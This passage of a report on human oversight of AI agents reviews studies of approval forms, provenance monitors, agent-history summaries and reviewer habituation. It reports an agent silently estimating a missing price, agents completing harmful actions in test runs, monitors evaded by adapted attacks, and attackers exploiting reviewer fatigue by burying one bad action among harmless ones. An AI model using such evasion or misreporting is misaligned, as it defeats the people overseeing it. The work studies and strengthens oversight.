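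Observations at a real polling place suggest the same. Appel reports in *Why Voters Should Mark Ballots by Hand* that a study by DeMillo, Kadel and Marks found that half of voters did not inspect their printed ballots at all. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests, or about a fifth of a second per contest.

Simplifying the printout did not help measurably either. Bernhard and colleagues printed some ballots with every candidate and others with only the voter's selections. Without extra help, two of the 31 people in each group reported the error. With so few detections, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

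A break in a pattern helped some voters notice the error. Of the 105 who had voted for one party throughout, 15 noticed it, and six of those wrote that an unexpected party had alerted them. One had voted Republican for governor and found a Libertarian selected on the paper ballot. Bernhard and colleagues suggest printing the party prominently, but caution that the effect needs more study.

An approval form can serve the same purpose as the voter's list by showing the expected value beside the actual one. If the form shows the old and new account numbers together, the approver can quickly compare them. For an agent's email, the form could show the recipient named by the user next to the recipient in the request. The expected values have to come from company records or the user's original instruction, not from the agent.

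Unlike many reviewers, voters also know what the screen should show, because they made the choices themselves a few minutes earlier. A reviewer who sees an agent's request for the first time may have no expectation to check it against, and so needs the comparison even more.

### When the emphasis misleads

A well-designed mark can improve decisions while taking attention away from everything else. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) showed 24 engineering students still images of two aircraft and asked them to press a key if the aircraft were going to collide. About half of the students also saw a diagram around one aircraft, with a red zone. A line from the aircraft showed its speed and direction. If the tip of the line was inside the red zone, the two aircraft were in conflict.

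| Measure | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Average time to respond to a conflict | 4.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Time looking at the aircraft with the diagram | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Time looking at the other aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |

Students with the diagram detected more conflicts, and did so faster. But they spent about half as much time looking at the other aircraft. This did no harm in the experiment because the diagram was always correct. If it had been missing an aircraft or using old data, the students would have been less likely to see evidence that it was wrong.

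The diagram also seems to have caused some mistakes. In six of the 18 images without a conflict, the line passed through the red zone but its tip ended outside it. Between 27% and 36% of students with the diagram wrongly reported a conflict in these images. They seem to have responded to the overlap with red instead of applying the rule. Reviewers could make a similar mistake on an approval form that uses red both for a changed bank account and for an invoice that is merely overdue.

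A risk label can lead reviewers to skip the rest of the form. If software puts "High risk" or "Low risk" at the top, a busy reviewer could refuse everything marked high and approve everything marked low, much like the simulated reviewer in the tests of the Verifiable Action Card. The reviewer's decisions would then be exactly as good as the software's, so the human review the company pays for would add nothing.

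A rough calculation shows when a label helps. Let *d* be the share of bad requests that the software labels as risky, and assume that the reviewer refuses all of them. Let *u* be the share of the remaining bad requests that the reviewer still catches by reading. The share caught in total is

*d* + (1 − *d*)·*u*

Suppose, in an invented example, that reviewers caught 60% of bad requests before the company introduced the label, and that the software labels half of the bad requests and reviewers catch all of those. If reviewers keep reading the unlabelled requests and catch 40% of the bad ones, the total rises to 70%. If they take a missing label as a sign of safety and catch only 10%, the total falls to 55%, below the original 60%. The example leaves out harmless requests that reviewers refuse because the software labelled them wrongly. An attacker who learns what triggers the label can also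 reduce the share of bad requests that the software labels.

None of these experiments tested a risk label on an approval form, so it is unclear to what extent a label would stop people reading the form. Still, designers can reduce that danger by emphasising the fact that makes a request risky instead of a verdict such as "High risk". Reviewers can judge a fact like "New account, confirmed using a number from the supplier's email" for themselves, whereas they would have to trust the verdict without seeing how it was calculated. Requests without a warning should not carry a green "Low risk" badge, because the software may have failed to recognise a problem.

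The emphasis should also depend on the request. A payment to Harrow Paper's usual account needs no amber band, and leaving it out helps keep the band noticeable, since repetition weakens emphasis. If the account has changed and an employee has confirmed the change by calling a number on file since 2020, the band should go on the account-change line. If the employee instead called the number in the supplier's email, the band should go on the line showing where the number came from.

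## Grouping related facts and stating their joint effect

An amber band can draw a reviewer's eye to one suspicious line, but in some bad requests every line looks acceptable on its own. The reviewer can find the reason to refuse only by comparing two lines or tracing a file back through several steps. For these requests, a designer can group the related facts, or have software work out their combined effect and state it in a sentence.

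### The proximity compatibility principle

According to the proximity compatibility principle, a display should put facts close together if people have to compare or combine them, and keep a fact apart if they have to judge it alone. Facts can be grouped by position on the screen or by a shared colour or format. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) gives the example of an aircraft's attitude indicator, where a single moving horizon shows both pitch and bank because pilots often need to combine them. The review *Proximity compatibility principle* also applies the idea to graphs and decision aids. *Information Access Effort* (2023) starts from the prediction that distance will harm tasks that combine two sources more than tasks that use only one.

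Andre and Wickens tested the principle in three experiments with 9, 8 and 10 students. In the first two, students saw five dials for 1.5 seconds. Three dials showed an aircraft's airspeed, bank and flap setting, and the other two were blank clutter. Students then had to combine the three readings to rate the risk of a stall in about three quarters of the trials, and recall one reading in the rest.

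The results for colour broadly fit the principle. Students were slower to rate the risk of a stall when each of the three dials had its own colour than when all the dials were the same colour. They recalled single readings less accurately when the three dials shared a colour that set them apart from the clutter. Their stall ratings seemed to improve with this shared colour, but that difference could be due to chance.

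Contrary to the principle, students did best when the three dials were furthest apart and worst when the spacing was intermediate. Andre and Wickens attribute this to the blank dials, which averaged 11.3 centimetres from the useful ones in the widest arrangement and 7.7 centimetres in the intermediate one. When they removed the blank dials in the third experiment, spacing no longer made a measurable difference.

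These experiments were small and showed dials only briefly, whereas a reviewer can look back and forth between two lines. They still suggest that a designer should move compared values together and keep irrelevant items away from them. On a payment form, a request number printed between the old and new account numbers might hinder the comparison more than a wide gap would.

### Three comparisons on an approval form

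| Comparison | What the form puts together | Source of the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Requested and actual recipient | The recipient the user named, above the full address in the request | The user's original instruction |
| Old and new value | The old account number above the new one, with the digits aligned | Company records |
| Restriction and outcome | The user's words "summary totals only", above a description of what the attachment contains | The user's instruction, and a record of how the agent made the file |

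Aligning two long account numbers lets the reviewer compare them digit by digit.

Facts that answer different questions can be shown separately. On the Harrow Paper form, the reviewer judges whether €18,400 is a plausible sum for paper, and separately whether the new account belongs to the supplier. The amount can therefore have its own line, with a space between it and a group containing the old account, the new account and the record of the telephone call. If one coloured box held everything, a familiar amount might make the unfamiliar account seem more trustworthy.

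For the first two comparisons, software only has to compare the requested value with a stored one. Comparing a restriction with an outcome is harder because no field in the request contains the outcome, so software has to reconstruct it from what the agent did earlier.

### What different forms reveal about the invoice file

In the invoice example, the request to send report.csv names an acceptable tool, recipient and file. However, the file contains raw rows, and the user had said to send the auditor only summary totals.

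Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier events. In a local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, the request itself contains the evidence. Highlighting the recipient can expose a local violation but would not help here, since the auditor is the right recipient.

The Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval form designed to deal with cumulative violations. It is connected to software that tracks where files come from. The table compares it with the three other forms in the experiment.

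| Form | What it shows in the invoice example | What the reviewer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | The agent wants to email a report to the auditor | Where the file's contents came from, which the form does not show |
| Exact arguments | The tool, report.csv and the auditor's address | The same |
| Restriction and time-ordered log | The arguments, "summary totals only" and every earlier event | Which events affect this attachment, and how |
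| Cumulative Consent Ledger | The same facts, with a statement connecting them | Whether the result breaks the restriction |

The log contains everything a careful reviewer needs, including entry E03, which records that the agent selected raw rows. But the reviewer has to find that entry, connect it to the creation of report.csv, recognise report.csv as the attachment and remember the restriction. In a 12-step workflow, most entries may have nothing to do with the attachment.

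The ledger connects those facts in a consequence statement directly above the buttons. The statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the email would send the file to the approved auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues based the form on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The form quotes the original restriction word for word, so reviewers don't have to rely on memory or on the agent's paraphrase.
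2. Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from recorded data, and the software checks again if the arguments change after approval.
3. Compose the consequence. One statement combines the pending action with the earlier steps that matter to it.
4. Keep every claim checkable. The form highlights the events behind the statement, lets the reviewer open them and shows any missing evidence as missing.

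The second principle gives the same protection that Agent Step-Up provides by signing a digest of the action. The third adds the attachment's history, which a truthful card for a single call lacks.

### How file ancestry supplies the statement

The ledger records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and never uses the agent's own account of them. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software gives the new file the ancestry of everything that went into it. In simplified notation:

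L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are its inputs, and L is the set of sources from which a file descends. The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's ancestry includes at least all the ancestries of its inputs. Suppose the agent makes report.csv from a blank template and a table of raw invoice rows. Both become ancestors of report.csv. If the agent then copies report.csv to final.csv, the copy inherits the same ancestors, so a harmless-looking name doesn't hide the file's origin.

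The rule is deliberately cautious because the agent may have read an input without copying anything from it. Ancestry alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because a file of summary totals also comes from the raw rows that the agent added up. The ledger therefore records the operation that produced each file and compares the user's restriction with how the agent derived the attachment.

Before a consequential action, the software predicts the combined effect and returns "unknown" if the record is too incomplete to judge, "violation" if the effect breaks the user's restriction, and "allowed" otherwise. Keeping "unknown" separate ensures that the software never treats missing evidence as evidence of safety.

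Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor on 120 scripted requests that broke a restriction and 120 matching harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the requests that broke a restriction (38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Among the harmless requests, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

They then removed parts of the monitor to see which mattered. Without the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier steps it caught only 16. Without the user's restriction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's own instruction. Incomplete records reduced detection to 51 of 80, and attacks adapted to evade the monitor reduced it to 60.

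In a separate test, the software blocked every action it classified as a violation or unknown. Two small language models, acting as agents, carried out harmful actions in 110 of 240 malicious runs without the block and in 13 with it. The number of harmless tasks they completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. However, in a test with incomplete records, blocking unknown actions cut completion to 76.7%.

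If software can block most violations, the consequence statement matters mainly for requests that software can't settle. For example, a table of subtotals for each supplier might or might not count as "summary totals", and the user may have to decide. Hossain and colleagues also suggest sending "unknown" cases to a reviewer, with the missing evidence stated on the form, instead of blocking them silently.

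### What organising the facts added

In the experiment with people, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the monitor worked, and every consequence statement was correct. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media. After two practice requests each, the volunteers made 960 decisions in total. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Besides approvals, the researchers measured comprehension, decision time and workload.

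| Form | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell from 66 out of 120 with the short description to 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. The log added facts, which accounts for the first 27 fewer approvals. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, so the further drop of 10 apparently came from organising them.

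That benefit is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The estimate adjusts for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between participants and scenarios.

The adjusted difference in legitimate approvals was −1.7 points, with an interval from −10.9 to 7.5, so the ledger may or may not have made people more reluctant to approve good requests. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher, but that interval also includes zero (−4.1 to 14.8). The clearest difference was that reviewers using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than those using the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

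The ledger still took twice as long as the short description. For someone who reviews 200 requests a day, an extra 17 seconds each would add almost an hour. A designer might therefore reserve the ledger for actions that could do serious harm.

The experiment also doesn't show which fact or feature helped most. The third form added both the user's restriction and the log, and either might explain most of its improvement over the exact arguments. The ledger added the statement but also rearranged the page and highlighted the relevant events, so even a definite benefit could not be credited to the statement alone.

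Results for different kinds of request suggest where the statement might fall short.

| Kind of bad request (groups overlap) | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Workflows of 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

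The ledger did no better than the log on violations with a link across several steps, where reviewers would seem to need the most help. The groups are too small to show that the statement is useless there. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement compresses too much when data passes through several files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. In an invented example, the form could show "raw invoice rows → notes.txt → draft table → report.csv", with each arrow opening the event that created the next file. Nobody has tested whether this would help.

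### Requirements and assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes another attempt to organise an agent's history, intended for people checking finished work. The researchers ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, using Magentic-UI's normal record of steps and screenshots. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three of those participants noticed. Many participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

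The second study compared three ways of summarising that record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written justification with phrases linked to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. For the aquarium, a requirement might be the correct ticket prices, and an assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington state.

| Summary | Wrong answers identified | Average time, all tasks |
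|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 s |
| Written justification with links | 52% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 s |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. The times also include participants thinking aloud. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart emphasises the process, and a sensible sequence of steps can still include a wrong price. But some participants found the specification hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events.

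For the third study, the researchers therefore linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record. Selecting a requirement scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it had not found the information, and a red cross meant it had found a contradiction. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the normal record and four with the new layout. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

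| Measure | Normal record | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants identified wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new layout, though this gain is uncertain because its 95% interval includes zero. They did not identify more wrong answers. They made two more correct judgements overall, both by accepting right answers that others had rejected.

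The effect on confidence is more worrying. With the normal record, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. With the new layout, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their doubts could no longer help them decide when to look again. This finding also comes from few decisions, and its interval only just excludes zero.

The ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so if that record was wrong about the agent having met a requirement, the checklist still showed a green tick. The checklist therefore repeated the agent's account in a tidier form. The ledger used trusted records, and its statements in the experiment were all correct. Reviewers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, which is the opposite of what happened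 with the checklist. The two studies differed in many other ways, but designers should be wary of any tick that depends on the agent's own account.

Listing assumptions may be more useful than ticking off requirements. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people received different prompts meant to make them think as they reviewed plans and drafts written by AI. They missed errors least often with prompts about assumptions and most often with "what if" questions. On an approval form, a line such as "Assumes that subtotals for each supplier count as summary totals" would show the reviewer a choice the agent made without asking.

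### If the statement is wrong

A consequence statement saves reviewers effort, so they may read nothing else. If the software has missed a step, a false statement could persuade them to approve a request they would have refused after reading the log. Hossain and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that every claim should link to evidence and that gaps should be visible.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, but some of its explanations contained objections to wrong answers.

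| What people could consult | Average time for a correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | about 26% | about 91% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | about 19% | about 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | about 60% | about 98% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from each group's average accuracy and acceptance rate. Explanations made people faster but also much more likely to accept a wrong answer. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people with explanations also accepted more right answers. An approval form with the same pattern would seem efficient unless someone measured how often people approved unsafe actions.

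People who saw the explanation could not open the article, so this experiment doesn't test whether links to evidence would have protected them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) come closer to testing this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. Their main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

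People who saw only search results and quoted evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm (64.0% with the evidence, 61.5% without help). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when it was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. People shown the verdict relied on it too much, even though they also had the quotations and links and were warned that the summary could mislead.

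This weakens the claim that links make a summary safe. It does support describing an effect without giving a verdict, as the ledger does, because showing evidence and reasoning without a verdict caused no statistically significant harm. The best design may also change with experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the participant pool had more practice, the evidence no longer measurably improved accuracy, and showing the verdict with a confidence score reduced accuracy.

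Stating gaps explicitly helps reviewers avoid a different mistake, overlooking missing information. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, explains that omissions can be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to recognise what is absent. A reviewer reading an incomplete history of report.csv has the same difficulty, and a blank space there could look as if nothing had happened. The form should therefore put a line such as "No record of where 40 of the 112 rows came from" in the consequence statement itself.

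That still leaves errors that the software doesn't detect. In the monitor's own test, seven of the 120 bad requests received neither an alert nor an "unknown", so the form would not have shown that anything was missing. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete consequence statements and measures how many they catch. No published experiment appears to have done this with an approval form. Such a study would need to include false statements that make a bad request look safe, and to record whether reviewers opened the linked events before they approved.

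## Keeping reviewers attentive when most requests are harmless

A reviewer who has read two hundred accurate consequence statements has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Two separate effects then make a bad request easier to miss. The first is habituation, in which the reviewer stops taking in the content of a familiar form. The second is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even if they are looking for them. Simplifying the form does not remove either effect.

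### How repetition weakens attention

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, measured habituation in 2014 with a deliberately dull task. Online workers had to dismiss as many pop-ups as they could by clicking Yes. A text field in each pop-up showed how many they had dismissed so far, a count they could safely ignore. After a set number of pop-ups, the field instead told them to click No to finish early. The researchers counted how many people clicked No the first time this message appeared.

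Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same software and published the counts from both experiments in *Replication* (2019). These are the results for the plain pop-up.

| Pop-ups before the message changed | Clicked No at once, 2014 | Clicked No at once, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 106 (47%) | 28 of 99 (28%) |
| 3 | 43 of 107 (40%) | 23 of 104 (22%) |
| 20 | 24 of 114 (21%) | 14 of 94 (15%) |

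In both experiments, repetition roughly halved the share of people who responded to the change. The 2014 experiment also had a longer condition, in which people dismissed pop-ups for 150 seconds, and the 2014 paper reports a threefold fall overall. People also sped up. In the 2019 experiment, the median time spent on the last pop-up before the change was 9.3 seconds for people who had seen one pop-up and 2.0 seconds for people who had seen twenty.

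The workers in these experiments lost nothing by missing the message. Busse and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 1,236 people, in which a mistake could cost money. Each dialog asked whether to open a message. Participants were supposed to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and reject those signed "Unknown". Some earned a bonus of 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost all of it if they accepted an unknown message. The bonus lowered the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. (The researchers later offered everyone the full amount.)

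With the plain dialog, people who began with twenty safe messages made wrong choices 16 percentage points more often than people who began with one. But only about one in twenty of the messages the first group saw were unknown, compared with about one in two for the second group, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from seeing the dialog many times and how much came from seldom finding anything wrong with it.

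Habituation can fade after a break. Busse and colleagues also describe brain-imaging studies in which visual activity dropped when people saw a familiar warning again. Changing the warning's appearance reduced the problem. A designer could vary an approval form in the same way, but reviewers would then have to search for fields that used to stay in one place.

### Why people miss rare problems even when they look

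In experiments on visual search, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. A person who almost always finds nothing may stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

Demanding stronger evidence is not necessarily careless, as a standard result in decision theory shows. Let π be the prevalence, meaning the share of requests that deserve refusal. Let C_f be the cost of refusing a good request and C_m the cost of approving a bad one. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a reviewer should refuse when

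P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | good) > ((1 − π) / π) × (C_f / C_m)

The left side is how many times more likely the evidence on the form is if the request is bad than if it is good. Suppose approving a bad request and refusing a good one are equally harmful. When half of all requests are bad, the threshold is 1, so any evidence that points towards a bad request justifies refusal. When one request in a hundred is bad, the threshold rises to 99. A reviewer whose only aim is to make as few mistakes as possible should then approve a request even if its evidence is fifty times more likely to come from a bad request than from a good one.

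If approving a bad request costs a thousand times as much as refusing a good one, the threshold falls to about 0.1 and the reviewer should refuse on weak evidence. But colleagues complain about a delayed payment the same day, while a reviewer may go months without learning that a refusal prevented a loss. This uneven feedback could push reviewers towards the higher threshold, even if their company would prefer the lower one.

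Expectations also affect where people look. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants uncovered each image by moving a small window across it. Weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image 70% of the time, and participants found them faster and more accurately there than elsewhere. They also detected more weapons with ten seconds per image than with five. Half of the images contained a weapon, so the experiment does not measure the effect of rarity, but it suggests that a reviewer who has only ever found mistakes in the amount may be slow to notice a bad attachment.

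### What a 97% approval rate shows

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention, because most requests may deserve approval. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 requests should be refused, and two very different reviewers have the same approval rate.

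| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every form and is slightly too cautious | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks that many users approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is weak evidence of inattention, since people can reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

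Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

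The fall from 17% to 5% fits both habituation and the prevalence effect, since the testers had seen more prompts and had learned to expect harmless ones. It may also partly reflect differences between the testers who reached the later prompts and those who didn't. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and sessions with many prompts may have involved different work or faster approvals. The testers were using an environment built for the study, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Even so, five out of six missed the command early in a session, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

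### Making the reviewer handle the critical field

One remedy is to keep the approval button disabled until the reviewer interacts with the critical field. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several versions of this idea. They told participants that the task was to evaluate online games. The third game's website appeared to need a software update, and a dialog asked for permission to install it. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

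The researchers compared twelve dialogs, and 2,277 people got far enough to see one. In the "reveal" version, the publisher's name appeared letter by letter over four seconds. In the "trace" version, participants had to move the pointer across the name, and in the "type" version they had to retype it. A highlighted version put the name in yellow on black and let people proceed immediately.

| Dialog | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher |
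|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53 of 87 (61%) | 64 of 101 (63%) |
| Highlighted | 37 of 94 (39%) | 71 of 110 (65%) |
| Reveal | 31 of 104 (30%) | 54 of 97 (56%) |
| Trace | 31 of 86 (36%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |
| Type | 31 of 96 (32%) | 50 of 84 (60%) |

With the plain dialog, the publisher's name made almost no difference to what people did. The other four versions reduced installations from the fake publisher much more than from the real one, although the result for tracing was not statistically significant. The highlight did nearly as well as the versions that slowed people down.

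Making people read the name did not always change their decision. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick the name out of a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tested the dialogs after heavy repetition, using an early version of the task with the changing message. Most participants dismissed pop-ups for 150 seconds before the message changed. Only 14% of those with the plain dialog responded to the new message the first time. The highlight, which had worked well when first seen, did no better at 15%. Response rates were 58% for tracing, 73% for typing, and 56% for a version that combined the letter-by-letter reveal with a moving highlight. This supports keeping the amber band for unusual requests.

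In the 2014 experiment, some of the slower dialogs also weakened with repetition, but tracing and typing, the two that forced people to interact with the text, did not. With tracing, the share who responded was 58% after one pop-up and 55% after twenty. In the 2019 repeat, that share fell from 51 of 93 people (55%) after one pop-up to 32 of 87 (37%) after twenty. Tracing still did more than twice as well as the plain dialog, but it doesn't seem immune to habituation. Busse and colleagues did not retest typing.

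The extra time tracing takes shrinks quickly with practice. In the 2019 experiment, people with one pop-up of practice took a median of 32 seconds to trace and answer, compared with 9 seconds for the plain dialog. After twenty pop-ups, they took 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.0. In the 2014 experiment, typing took longer and did not get faster with practice, and many participants found it annoying.

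These percentages may overstate how well the slower dialogs work. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues note that people annoyed by a disabled Yes button had an extra reason to try No once it became available. Dismissing pop-ups for a few minutes is also very different from reviewing payments for months.

### Re-entering a fact or giving a reason

Typing a value copied from the form shows that the reviewer looked at it, but not that the value is right, since a clerk could accurately copy a thief's account number. The form helps more if it requires the reviewer to enter something they should know independently, or to address the fact that makes the request risky.

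Hospitals have tried a similar step to stop clinicians placing orders in the wrong patient's record. In a trial that Adelman and colleagues reported in 2013, some clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, and others had to re-enter it. Both steps reduced wrong-patient orders. Re-entry reduced them more, but took longer. Re-entering the identity lets clinicians discover a mismatch because they, like voters, usually know what the screen should show, whereas many payment reviewers do not.

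Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers to think about their reasons when the stakes are high. The form might include the question "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or have reviewers state what evidence would change their mind. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor their judgement. For an invoice, reviewers could enter how much they expect to pay before seeing the amount requested.

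Their position paper does not test these questions on approval forms. The comparison of prompts for reviewing AI-written plans offers some indirect support, since people missed errors least often with prompts about assumptions. Giving a required reason could also become a habit, and a reviewer who types "matches invoice" two hundred times may stop checking whether it does. A question about a specific fact, such as who confirmed the new account, would be harder to answer with a stock phrase than a box labelled "Reason". Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

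### Choosing when to ask

The other main remedy is to ask less often. One way is to request approval at useful points in a task instead of before every step or only at the end. Salerno and colleagues describe how Zhou and colleagues treated this as a scheduling problem. In that work, 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming once at the end, though this doesn't show that they caught more errors.

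A simple calculation, which is not taken from that work, shows what such a schedule has to balance. Suppose an agent makes an error with a small probability *p* at each step, and a check takes *c* seconds and always finds the error. If someone checks every *k* steps, an error spoils about *k*/2 steps of work on average, each of which takes *r* seconds to redo. The expected cost per step is

*c*/*k* + *p*·*r*·*k*/2

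The expected time spent on checks and rework is lowest when a reviewer checks every *k* = √(2*c*/(*p*·*r*)) steps, where *c* is the time a check takes, *p* is the chance of an error at each step, and *r* is the time needed to redo a step. With a 20-second check, a 1% chance of error and 60 seconds to redo a step, the best interval is about eight steps. The formula applies only to work that someone can redo. It does not cover actions such as transferring money or deleting a file, which need approval immediately beforehand, however recent the last approval was.

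Software can also settle the easy requests and send only the rest to a person. Suppose, in an invented example, that 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A filter approves 900 harmless requests but also lets one bad one through. The reviewer now sees 99 requests, of which 9 are bad, so prevalence rises from 1% to 9%. If the filter misses a share *m* of the bad requests, it improves safety only when

(1 − *m*)·*b* > *a*

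where *a* is the share of bad requests that the reviewer caught before, and *b* is the share they catch among those the filter sends. If the reviewer used to catch half, they now have to catch more than 56% to make up for the one that got through.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this trade-off in a simulation, with no human reviewers. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first *C* reviews and then gets worse with each one:

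r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here r is the probability of judging a dangerous action correctly, and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With *C* = 25, r is 0.6 at the 45th review and reaches its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th. Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions and varied the number that software sent to the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that ran at that share | Dangerous actions that ran when the reviewer saw everything |
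|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was never the safest choice, but this follows from the assumed formula, as Turan says. The formula also leaves out any recovery through rest. Two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work, where most requests are harmless.

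The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one bad action among many harmless ones. When software sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 to have any chance of success.

### Letting software or standing rules decide

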